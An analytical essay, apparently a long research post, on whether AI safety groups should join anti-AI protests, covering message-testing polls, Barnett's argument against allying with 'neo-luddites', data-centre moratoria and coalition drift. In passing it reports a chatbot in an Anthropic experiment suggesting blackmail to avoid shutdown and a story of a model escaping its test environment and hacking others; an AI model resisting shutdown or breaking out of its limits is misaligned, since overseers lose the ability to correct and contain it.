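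McCoy replies that protesters arrive with demands of their own. McCoy told Ford that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. If safety organisations stay out of politics, their concerns "will be left out". By the time legislators ask for a draft, they may already have promised voters a moratorium on data centres or a ban on chatbots for children, in which case an institute with a bill about testing advanced models will have come too late.

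The two London marches are a small example of this influence. February's coalition, which included PauseAI, asked for a pause in frontier research, while Pull the Plug's invitation to December's march with Extinction Rebellion didn't mention extinction. We would expect this difference if a march's demands depend on who helps write them, though two marches can't establish a pattern. It also suggests that the influence may last only as long as the participation does.

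A safety organisation's influence over a protest group will depend on what it contributes. Social Change Lab's article named five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. In June 2025 the Lab thought that AI had little beyond scattered grievances. Data-centre campaigns have since supplied plenty of grievances, and nobody can arrange a triggering event or should want to, since most are disasters. Safety organisations could most readily provide credible speakers and money. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) puts the share of global AI funding that goes to civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1%. This suggests that a modest grant could buy a lot of attention from a protest group, although almost any charitable cause would look tiny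 beside the AI industry's budgets.

Money and speakers don't guarantee agreement on a goal. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement can include very different groups because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. Rogers was unsure whether the groups worried about AI could ever agree on a similar shared goal, but suggested that they might if they met regularly. If she is right, a safety organisation would gain influence by attending many meetings over several years, which is a bigger commitment than sending a speaker to a rally.

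The power and influence arguments for outreach are also in tension. Ford writes that safety advocates may have to give up some control of their own narrative to harness public anger. The power argument therefore depends on advocates accepting other people's priorities, while the influence argument depends on other people accepting theirs. An organisation might manage some of both, but it should expect to have less control over what a larger crowd demands. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that the larger crowd is worth this loss of control, because a popular movement can't revise technical demands as fast as the technology changes.

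### From familiar harms to severe risks

Sherman worries mainly about extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". A parent who comes to a meeting about chatbots and children may leave wondering whether anyone can control these systems. This approach works only if nearby harms move people to act when extinction doesn't, and if those people then come to care about severe risks. Researchers have studied what moves people to act much more than what those people later come to care about.

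The most-quoted figures come from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit run by former marketers. For *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), it surveyed more than 10,000 people in June 2025, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Some 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. According to news reports, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI, but that doesn't mean few people worry about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), partly written by Seismic's own staff, cites several polls, including Seismic's, in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and reports that the figure has held steady. The entrepreneur's post claims that Seismic saw this concern fall from 67% to 36% in two years, but Seismic's staff are the better guide to their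 own data.

When Seismic asked people to name important problems unprompted, AI came well below war, climate change and unemployment. It may rank higher now. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. If AI has become a political issue in its own right, campaigners have less need to approach it through other issues. But the public isn't uniformly hostile to AI. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 Americans by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said AI was moving too fast, yet optimists about its future slightly outnumbered pessimists, by 44% to 41%.

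People don't always act on their worries, so Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short statements, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen statements was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Ford writes that existential risk is last "across every demographic", which is nearly right for this test, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

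The method is good at ranking messages against each other, but it can't show how well any of them works. All of them might persuade many people, or hardly anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and their difficulty in caring about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. All three are plausible, but the message test didn't examine them. The focus groups also raised a problem for the winning theme. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

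Social Change Lab ran a more demanding test in Britain in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Lab registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index appears to set the strongest theme at 100, so extinction's score is relative to that theme and isn't the percentage of readers who were ready to act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

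Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The countries may differ, but the tests also offered different options. The American test had no statements about the environment, and the British one didn't cover children's use of AI companions. Extinction came last in both, and since the tests used different methods in different countries, that finding is fairly solid.

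It is less certain that people would act as their answers suggest. To fund its tests, Social Change Lab applied on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, and acknowledged there that messages which work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise anyone outside it. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a 2026 study by climate researchers in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions worked better when the researchers tried both on 350,000 people.

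A later Social Change Lab trial, *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), found that messages changed attitudes more readily than behaviour. The trial gave around 3,500 British adults one of several texts. All five messages about protest rights improved people's attitudes, and three made people more willing to act. Only the message describing successful protests changed what people did, raising the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by two percentage points. The trial was not about AI, but the result supports Sherman's view that the main task is to persuade people that they can make a difference.

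Extinction can still attract an audience. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". Watching a video takes less effort than signing a petition, so this is compatible with the message tests, but it counts against the idea that most people refuse to think about the subject.

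Evidence that people move from nearby harms to severe ones is thinner. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest. It reports on focus groups held in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to register their reactions to messages. All four groups responded well to a story that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with a future catastrophe. These reactions don't show that anyone's concerns changed for long. The participants were also led through the whole story, whereas a person who joins a campaign about water may never hear the rest of it, which would be a reason for a safety organisation to attend and tell it.

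A speaker who does attend has little reason to hide the severe risks. The entrepreneur's post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

Some allies, however, will refuse to take up the concern about extinction risk. One reader of the post replied that this risk was "massively overblown", and that a movement devoted to it would help AI companies with their marketing. The same reader would gladly join a movement about the harms already visible. A safety organisation could still work with such a person on a shared demand, but would be wrong to count on converting them.

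Laws prompted by familiar harms might also help address severe ones, whatever individual protesters come to believe. After the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl, her father campaigned against the harmful posts that Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than such posts, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The entrepreneur hopes that laws about children or jobs will similarly lead to the testing and incident reporting that advanced AI needs, but concedes this is unproven. A regulator with powers over chatbots for teenagers would still need new expertise, and probably a new law, before it could judge whether a company should train a more powerful model.

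### What researchers might learn

Singh, who grew up in India, objects to a small group in rich countries designing solutions for people it never hears from. Ford makes the point with examples: graduates who can't find a first job, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. These people feel AI's effects most directly, and few work in AI safety. Some insiders accept the criticism. In a survey from about 2024 that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, they mainly complained that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

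Talking to outsiders can also teach researchers how to explain AI risk. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded Palisade Research, practised on strangers in bars and airports. Technical terms meant nothing to them, but when he told them plainly that everyone might die, they usually wanted to hear more. The message tests would lead us to expect the opposite. One explanation is that people can ask questions in a conversation but not in a survey.

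None of this strictly requires contact with a protest group. The people in the bars weren't protesters, and protesters aren't representative of the public. They may also be wrong about the facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, thinks many of them are wrong about data centres' water use. *Messages, frames and messengers* suggests copying Climate Outreach, a British charity that divides the population into seven groups by their values, works out whom each group trusts, and shares the results for free. An organisation that wants to know what the public thinks would learn more from this kind of research than from protesters.

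But a survey can only measure the concerns its designers thought to include. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reported on a study of 16 concerns, in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Seismic's message test covered none of these three. It also left out the environment, the theme that did best in Britain five months later, although Americans were already organising against data centres over water and electricity. A researcher who had attended one of their meetings would probably have added it. A safety organisation that wants to learn from protesters at very little risk could sensibly start by showing a draft questionnaire to a few campaigners and asking what is missing.

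## Would the protesters' demands reduce the risks that safety organisations worry about?

A safety organisation can learn from protesters without supporting their demands. If it does support a demand, that demand may become law, and a copyright rule or a ban on data centres will affect AI in the same way whatever its supporters' reasons were. The law could reduce severe risks, increase them, or leave them much the same.

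Matthew Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, posted on LessWrong in December 2022, was an early argument that such demands would help safety only by luck. That month, digital artists staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on the portfolio site ArtStation. A few people were reportedly planning to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Barnett called such opponents of AI "neo-luddites", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Some of Barnett's friends thought it worth joining forces with the artists anyway, because anything that slowed AI would give researchers more time to make it safe.

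### Barnett's argument

Barnett agreed that delay would probably be good if AI progress were a single quantity that people could only speed up or slow down. But progress depends on several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and algorithms (the methods by which a system learns). A law that restricts one input still lets companies increase or improve the others. It also affects the kind of AI they build, because a system developed when data is scarce will differ from one developed when computing power is scarce, and one of them may be easier to align. The artists had chosen their restriction to protect their incomes, so any improvement in the kind of AI that companies build would be a coincidence.

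Barnett wanted differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, rather than simple delay. The aim is for the protective technologies to arrive first. On this view, a rule that delayed powerful AI by two years but delayed the methods for controlling it by three would leave the world worse off. A government could also help without slowing anything, for instance by funding research on how to detect deceptive models.

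Barnett gave copyright as an example of a rule that might get this wrong. If Congress let companies train models only on permissively licensed work, such as books in the public domain, the models might resemble people from more than 95 years ago, and alignment researchers might lose access to the data they needed. One reader added that models acquire human values mainly by imitating what people write. If so, excluding most living people's writing would make the models' grasp of those values less reliable.

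Bad rules may also be hard to replace. Barnett thought that a country choosing its first system of AI regulation had more freedom than one trying to switch systems later. A safety organisation that backs a poor rule because it is "better than nothing" might therefore lose the chance to get a good one.

Restrictions also risk creating an overhang, a burst of progress when they end. Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years, while companies keep building data centres and their computing power doubles each year. When the ban ends, a company can train a model with four times the computing power it had at the start. It will skip the intermediate models, whose failures might have taught researchers something. Barnett mentioned overhang but gave more weight to how poorly the artists' demands were targeted.

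### Replies from other readers

Several readers thought Barnett had argued against a position nobody held. They said that working with artists on one measure wouldn't commit anyone to the rest of the artists' agenda, and that a successful alliance would look for measures both sides wanted. Barnett accepted much of this. In the essay, Barnett had not objected to people who supported delay while openly giving different reasons for it. In the comments, Barnett urged caution about hasty policies and opposed funding the artists' lobbying group, but did not ask people to refuse all contact with artists.

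Another reader pointed out that a rule that hampers alignment research can still be worth having if it hampers dangerous research more. Strict copyright would make image generators more expensive to build and less profitable, which would reduce the revenue of companies racing to build more powerful AI. It might also set a legal precedent for regulating other kinds of AI. The reader challenged Barnett to describe how a copyright law could harm alignment research more than it harms the work that makes AI powerful. Barnett's essay contains no answer. A different reader doubted that alignment researchers would lose much, since the data most useful to them, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was unlikely to be public anyway.

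The artists' demands were also milder than Barnett's example. A reader who sympathised with them said they wanted companies to ask permission or pay, as companies already tended to do with music because its owners enforced copyright more aggressively. These limits had probably made Dance Diffusion, a music generator, harder to build. The reader asked whether they had made it less aligned than Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and couldn't see how anyone would tell.

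Two other replies gave reasons for caution. One reader feared that copyright limits would slow responsible projects in Western countries without affecting less responsible ones elsewhere. The other thought most limits on data and computing power might well do good, but described how a limit could backfire. Building a powerful AI with proper safeguards probably takes more computing power than building the same AI without them. Today's methods might also produce powerful AI by brute force, without anyone understanding the result, but that would probably take more computing power than either. The ideal limit would then rule out brute force and still allow the safe design. A much stricter limit would block all three routes and delay powerful AI. But if a government then relaxed it gradually, developers would be able to build the version without safeguards first. The reader called the conclusion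 uncertain, since nobody knows how much computing power each route needs.

Barnett made a large exception for the case in which very powerful AI was less than five years away. There might then be little left to do except help vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed rules, an approach Barnett called "desperate, but sensible".

### How the argument has aged

Those five years end in December 2027. Anyone who now expects very powerful AI within a year or two can claim Barnett's exception. Some of the danger has already arrived. By 2026 the American government had ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models because of their cybersecurity capabilities. But if very powerful AI is that close, slow-acting rules are less useful, and several of the protesters' demands would take years to have any effect.

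Barnett expected that with more time, people would get other chances to regulate AI explicitly to prevent extinction. This has held up fairly well. Three states now have transparency laws for the most advanced models, and a bill in Congress quotes an estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. A safety organisation that refused to back the artists in 2022 didn't miss its only opportunity to support regulation.

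The fear of being stuck with bad rules seems less justified than it did, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and the EU has moved to loosen its AI Act. But most of the rules in Barnett's argument would be statutes, which are harder to repeal than executive orders.

The copyright example is the most outdated. Companies now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, so human writing influences a model's behaviour less than it did in 2022. The protesters' demands have also changed, and the largest campaigns now want to stop data centres, which would restrict computing power instead of data. Many safety researchers would also choose to restrict computing power, because large collections of chips are easier to count and harder to hide than text files. The happy coincidence that Barnett thought unlikely may therefore have happened, but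 only if stopping a data centre reduces the computing power available for training the most powerful models.

### Do local bans slow AI down?

Andy Masley, a blogger best known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's use of water and electricity, argued in 2026 that local bans mostly move construction elsewhere. Masley also worries about severe risks from AI, and so would have reason to welcome the bans if they worked. A data centre for training models mainly needs power and empty land, and America has a lot of both. Masley says all the data-centre buildings of 2028 will cover about as much land as Disney World. Power is harder to find than land, but when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it.

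Some supporters of moratoria accept that local bans can push projects into neighbouring districts. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives this as a reason for a national ban.

Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that one state's year-long ban on data centres would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley says the estimate is based on the assumption that developers build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. If some projects move, the delay would be shorter.

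A rough calculation shows what else an estimate like this depends on:

Delay = (share of the year's new computing power that the ban removes) × (share of AI progress that depends on new computing power) × 8,760 hours in a year

If half of AI progress depends on new computing power, a state that would have hosted 1% of it delays AI by about 44 hours. Under the same assumption, Narayanan's figure of 5 to 10 hours requires a share of only 0.1% to 0.2%, far below the 2% that each of the 50 states would have if construction were spread evenly. The figure therefore fits a state with little planned construction, or a view that progress depends much less on new buildings. Even a state that would have hosted a tenth of all new computing power would delay AI by only about 18 days.

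The location of the most advanced training matters more than such averages. Masley says it happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and knew of no local ban that had affected any of them. Most of the data centres that residents block would have run finished models for customers, so a ban might make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while companies went on training more powerful models. Masley thinks this would be bad for safety, because the public would know less about what the models can do.

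Training and serving customers are less separate than this suggests. Companies can often use the same chips for both, so a company short of computing power has to cut back on one or the other. Customers also bring in revenue that helps pay for training. One of Barnett's readers used the same reasoning to predict that copyright limits would slow risky research.

Local opposition may also hurt the industry more than Masley allows. In *The Gap Between the Press Release and the Power Grid*, Gradient Flow describes how scattered zoning disputes have grown into a better-organised movement, and doubts that companies will finish many of their announced campuses on schedule. Data Center Watch's totals for blocked and delayed projects support this view, but settling the disagreement would require knowing how many of those projects developers later built elsewhere, which the totals don't show.

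Local bans could make severe risks harder to manage. The most powerful models currently need a few enormous campuses, whose size and heat make them relatively easy for a government or treaty inspector to find. Masley points out that pressure to spread computing power across smaller buildings would make it harder to find, and pressure to build abroad would put more of it outside American control. Masley describes most of these views as speculative and the backlash's overall effect on safety as neutral to somewhat negative.

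### A national moratorium

Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with export controls strict enough to stop China catching up. Developers couldn't avoid such a ban by moving to the next county, and might not be able to avoid it by moving abroad.

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would do something like this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. Companies could not build or upgrade such a site until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions. The draft doesn't define upgrading, so it is unclear whether companies could replace old chips with better ones. If so, computing power would keep growing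 inside existing buildings.

How soon a moratorium would slow AI depends on whether it covers sites already under construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. A ban that applied only to new projects would have little effect for a year or more. The Sanders draft would work faster because it also stops construction that has already begun. Even so, companies would keep the computing power they had, could shift some of it from serving customers to training, and would go on improving their algorithms.

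The bill's conditions for ending the moratorium are meant to satisfy many different groups. The federal government would have to review AI products before their release to ensure that they don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". New laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would have to create union jobs without raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or taking subsidies, and the affected communities could reject any proposed centre.

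Only the review before release deals directly with severe risks, and it wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a company trained and used internally for research without releasing it. The other conditions matter to safety mainly because they would be hard to meet, which could make the moratorium last a long time. But Congress could end the moratorium at any point by passing a weaker law, and it might well address electricity bills and drop the review.

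The bill's unusually broad export controls would ban the export of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean every country. This answers the objection that an American moratorium would let other countries catch up, at least for those that depend on American hardware. The ban would do less to stop China from making its own chips. It would also cover America's allies, whose cooperation the United States would need for a treaty.

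The bill has more support in Congress than it had in the spring, but is still a long way from becoming law. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that after the Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, a group of current and incoming House Democrats held a press conference to urge its passage. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, hosted the event. One speaker, Jim McGovern, is the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also included a moratorium among his plans and urged his party to act before it lost its majority. If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. They would also need Trump's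 signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

States have moved only slightly faster. The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 that had considered or were considering a moratorium by June 2026. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. New York imposed a statewide halt by executive order in July. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that a bill with stringent regulations was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December. Two rival data-centre bills failed in Colorado in 2026, and Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers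 to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026) reports that legislators are now drafting a moratorium on the largest centres.

Construction may slow down even if none of these bills passes. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes the autumn's fall in AI shares mainly to doubts about revenue, which had already hurt them before the election. It cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. If companies cancel projects because they can't pay for them, it will be hard to tell how much the protesters contributed. A moratorium would also make less difference, because some of the buildings it banned would never have been financed.

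### Data centres as a bargaining chip

A safety organisation might support a moratorium that barely slows AI if it would make the industry accept better rules. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the AI safeguards campaign group Public First Action, hinted at this when Sanders announced the bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his warning that the White House was taking a risk by relying on very limited regulation. If that failed, he said, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". A company facing a ban on new buildings might decide that mandatory testing is cheaper.

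The industry seems to take the threat seriously. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, found that AI advocates feared New York's pause would encourage Democrats elsewhere to impose restrictions. However, Masley notes that the large AI companies spend little of their revenue on opposing the backlash and mostly build somewhere else. Both accounts may be right, since a company can avoid one county's ban and still fear that such bans will spread to the whole country.

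It is less clear that the industry would adopt safety measures to placate its opponents. Addressing voters' complaints about electricity would be cheaper. In March technology leaders committed in Washington to paying for the electricity their data centres use. Hawley has also co-sponsored a bill that would make data centres provide their own power so that household bills don't rise. Such concessions could satisfy many campaigners without reducing the risk from advanced AI.

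How far that would satisfy the public depends on what people dislike about data centres. Masley cites a poll by the news site Heatmap that let people explain their opposition in their own words, and very few gave a reason related to AI safety. *The American people really hate data centers*, a post on LessWrong, argues that local harm can't be the main reason either, because people would now rather live near a coal plant, which is far more dangerous to its neighbours. Arguments about costs and benefits also changed few minds. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) goes further and says voters want a pause on AI itself. Krueger is an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, so he has an interest in reading the election that way. If he is right, cheaper electricity won't end the protests and the industry will have to offer more, though the poll answers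 suggest it might not have to.

Even a successful moratorium could make other AI laws less likely. Masley worries that voters will see the candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than the one who wants to regulate dangerous models. Politicians who have passed a moratorium may feel that they have met the public's demand for action and see the next AI bill as unnecessary. Critics with different politics share some of this worry. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, fear that data centres distract from the power of the companies that own them. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, argues that moratoria won't give the public control over how AI develops.

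The Sanders bill is some evidence against this, because it uses the moratorium to demand a law on AI products. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, a critique of the bill, credits Sanders as one of the few politicians to justify a moratorium on safety grounds. When a reader objected that the critique had overlooked the extinction warnings in the bill's text, its author replied in Asterisk that Sanders' public statement had begun with electricity, the environment and jobs. But his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* opens by calling for a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", so his public messages have varied.

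A safety organisation could support the moratorium on condition that it cannot end until companies are required to test their most powerful models, including those they use internally. It could do this without repeating false claims about water. This approach makes sense only if the organisation has enough influence to keep the condition in the bill during negotiations. If the condition is dropped, the organisation will have helped to win cheaper electricity but not the testing requirement.

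### The other common demands

Protesters' remaining demands vary even more in how relevant they are to severe risks. Rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content would help people recognise fakes, and one of Barnett's readers judged them slightly good for AI safety, but they would not limit how powerful a model can be.

Liability rules would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause, which would give them a reason to test their models more carefully. This incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, and after extinction there would be nobody to sue. Liability for smaller accidents could still reduce severe risks if the same careless habits cause both.

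Job protections, such as the Writers Guild's limits on AI scripts, reduce what AI companies can earn by replacing people. They don't affect the kind of automation that worries many safety researchers most, in which AI companies use their own models to build more powerful ones. A law that covered this would have to restrict what the companies do in-house, and few trade unions are asking for that.

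A pause on frontier training, meaning the training of the most powerful models, matches safety organisations' concerns most closely of all the demands. It is also the hardest to enforce, because governments would have to check what companies in both China and the United States were doing with chips they already owned. If companies kept building data centres during the pause, it would create a larger overhang than a ban on construction would, so a pause would be safer with a limit on new computing power. Krueger wants governments to target the chips, which would limit new computing power wherever the data centres were.

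The table compares the demands as protesters usually make them. The effects it lists are judgements based on the arguments above, because nobody has measured how any of these rules changes the chance of a catastrophe.

| Demand | Likely effect on severe risks | Main uncertainty | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in training data | Small, and could go either way | Whether it slows dangerous research more than alignment research, and whether developers abroad gain ground | Artists and voice actors |
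| Labels on AI-generated content | Slightly helpful against deception, with almost no effect on training | Whether people who want to deceive can remove the labels | Anti-AI art campaigners and some safety researchers |
| Liability for harm | Moderately helpful for accidents that a company could pay for, weak for the worst outcomes | Whether courts can trace harm to a particular model | Unions and a conservative think tank have signed a general call for accountability |
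| Local data-centre moratoria | Close to none, and harmful if computing power becomes harder to monitor | How many blocked projects developers build elsewhere | Residents, environmental groups and many town and county governments |
| National data-centre moratorium | Possibly large if it lasts for years and export controls work | Whether Congress would trade it away for cheaper electricity, and how fast algorithms improve meanwhile | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, the AI Now Institute and more than 200 environmental groups; Hawley has called for a moratorium too |
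| Job protections | Small, through lower revenue for AI companies | Whether they would ever cover AI research inside the companies | Trade unions, the Writers Guild and Sanders |
| Pause on frontier training | Potentially the largest, if several countries can verify it | Whether China would take part, and what happens when the pause ends | PauseAI, the coalition behind London's February march, and Krueger; Irreplaceable wants a broader freeze on AI development |

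## Can a safety organisation keep its message inside a broad coalition?

A pause on frontier training is the demand closest to safety organisations' concerns, but few anti-AI protesters are there to ask for one. An organisation that joins them risks message drift, in which aims that supporters care about more gradually replace the campaign's original aim.

In September 2025 Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued that a popular movement for AI safety would probably drift in this way. Leicht wanted to dissuade funders from building such a movement, but the argument also applies to an organisation that joins someone else's coalition, because it depends on what the supporters want, not on who recruited them.

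### Why Leicht expects a takeover

Leicht argues that a sizeable movement would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies, because arguments about machines escaping human control have persuaded few supporters of AI regulation. The movement would also have to speak to these recruits in simple claims.

People with such different motives can act together if they agree on a demand. Leicht argues that members commit to a vague idea and a specific request, and judge the movement by its progress towards that request. Leaders who drop it for a better one can look like traitors, and the argument over what to ask for next may split the movement. Leicht's example of a movement that held together is Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, whose supporters had many grievances but wanted the same policy. Leicht takes the weak results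 of UKIP, the anti-EU party, after the 2016 referendum as a sign that this unity didn't carry over to other issues. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later took many of its voters to the Brexit Party and then to Reform UK, which campaigns mainly on immigration.

A demand about AI is harder to keep fixed, because the policies that would reduce severe risks change with the technology. They depend on how close Chinese models are to American ones, how companies divide computing power between training models and running them, and which stage of training adds the most capability. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand two years later. Leicht thinks the same of a rule for models trained with about 10^25 operations, although the EU's AI Act uses that number.

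Supporters also can't tell whether they are winning, because no figure tracks the risk of extinction the way a count of deaths tracks road safety. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without a quarrel because everyone agrees that deaths should fall. In AI safety, some apparent victories may make matters worse. If a company responds to pressure by keeping its most powerful model for internal use, protesters may celebrate while outsiders lose the chance to examine it.

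Leicht expects members in this position to turn to causes with clearer targets, such as bias, pollution or corporate power, and expects those causes to eventually dominate the movement. The safety organisation would then lose influence over politicians too. If a crowd simply wants AI regulated, a legislator can choose from many laws that would please it, most of which would do little about severe risks.

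### One word for several aims

Partners can also want different things without noticing, if they use the same word for them. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, called such partnerships "conflationary alliances" in a 2023 LessWrong essay about consciousness. He had asked people what they meant by "consciousness", and their answers ranged from being awake to feeling pain to being aware of one's own thoughts. They agreed that consciousness was valuable, and Critch argued that the word's vagueness helped them keep agreeing, because insisting on a definition would have revealed that they were defending different things.

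"AI safety" could easily work the same way. A parent may mean a chatbot that doesn't encourage self-harm, a civil rights lawyer may mean a hiring system that treats applicants equally, and an alignment researcher may mean a system that people can still switch off. All of them could sign a letter asking for safe AI. But they would disagree once a legislator asked what the law should require, and the largest group would probably decide the answer.

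LessWrong readers raised this worry in early 2026, when Miller announced PauseAI UK's march with Pull the Plug, a group mainly concerned with AI's present harms. Miller wrote that most people in AI safety favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings once they meet partners who don't emphasise existential risk. One reader doubted that most people favoured such coalitions and feared that a conflationary alliance would backfire.

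Another reader thought the main problem was that people don't understand that AI companies are aiming at systems far more capable than any human, that nobody knows how to control such systems reliably, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Audiences tend to slip back into imagining a better chatbot, and the reader found this more likely when present harms were discussed without connecting them to these points. The reader also thought the policies that would help a lot were radical, such as a pause negotiated with China or a rule that no private individual may own more than eight of the chips used for AI. Politicians would adopt such policies only if the people involved had a nearly accurate picture of the danger, which a crowd protesting about something else wouldn't provide.

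The strength of this objection depends on who has to understand the message. In the 1980s governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Ministers and their advisers could have explained the chemistry, but most of the voters who approved could not. However, those voters had to give up little, because manufacturers found substitutes for use in aerosols and fridges. Stopping frontier training would require people to give up much more, and supporters who had joined over copyright might drop out when they learned how much.

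The same reader would have felt differently if a helpful policy were already politically feasible and only needed more votes. Some modest policies may be in that position. For example, PauseAI UK has proposed letting victims of cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways report them to Britain's AI Security Institute, and a legislator could support this without holding any view on superintelligence. A broad coalition is therefore more useful to an organisation whose next goal is a modest law than to one that wants a treaty.

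### Ways of holding on to a demand

PauseAI's main safeguard against diluting its message is its name. Miller argues that campaigners are often tempted to water down their demands for short-term gain, and that a group called PauseAI would be embarrassed to do so. The group also tries to connect present harms to future ones by presenting job losses, autonomous weapons and extinction as points on a single scale that the world moves along as AI becomes more powerful. This partly answers the reader who found present harms a distraction, since a machine that can do most jobs is plainly a step towards one that is hard to control. The connection is less convincing for complaints about copyright or water use.

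A name can't be revised when the technology changes, and Leicht's main point was that fixed demands have the same problem. One solution is to demand a body to write and revise the rules. British climate campaigners did something similar. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, wanted a law making the government cut greenhouse gas emissions every year. Development charities, churches and wildlife groups, which had different reasons for caring about the climate, were also campaigning for action. The Climate Change Act 2008 set a target for 2050 and created an expert committee to advise on the limit for each five-year period. Campaigners could keep asking for lower emissions while the committee worked out the details.

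PauseAI's proposal has the same structure, with an international agency deciding when developers can safely build more powerful systems. PauseAI's members can then keep demanding a pause while the agency changes its criteria. Miller leaves specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to draft treaties, and PauseAI UK's staff lobby for smaller measures, including a law on AI companies' liability, that the marchers don't need to keep track of.

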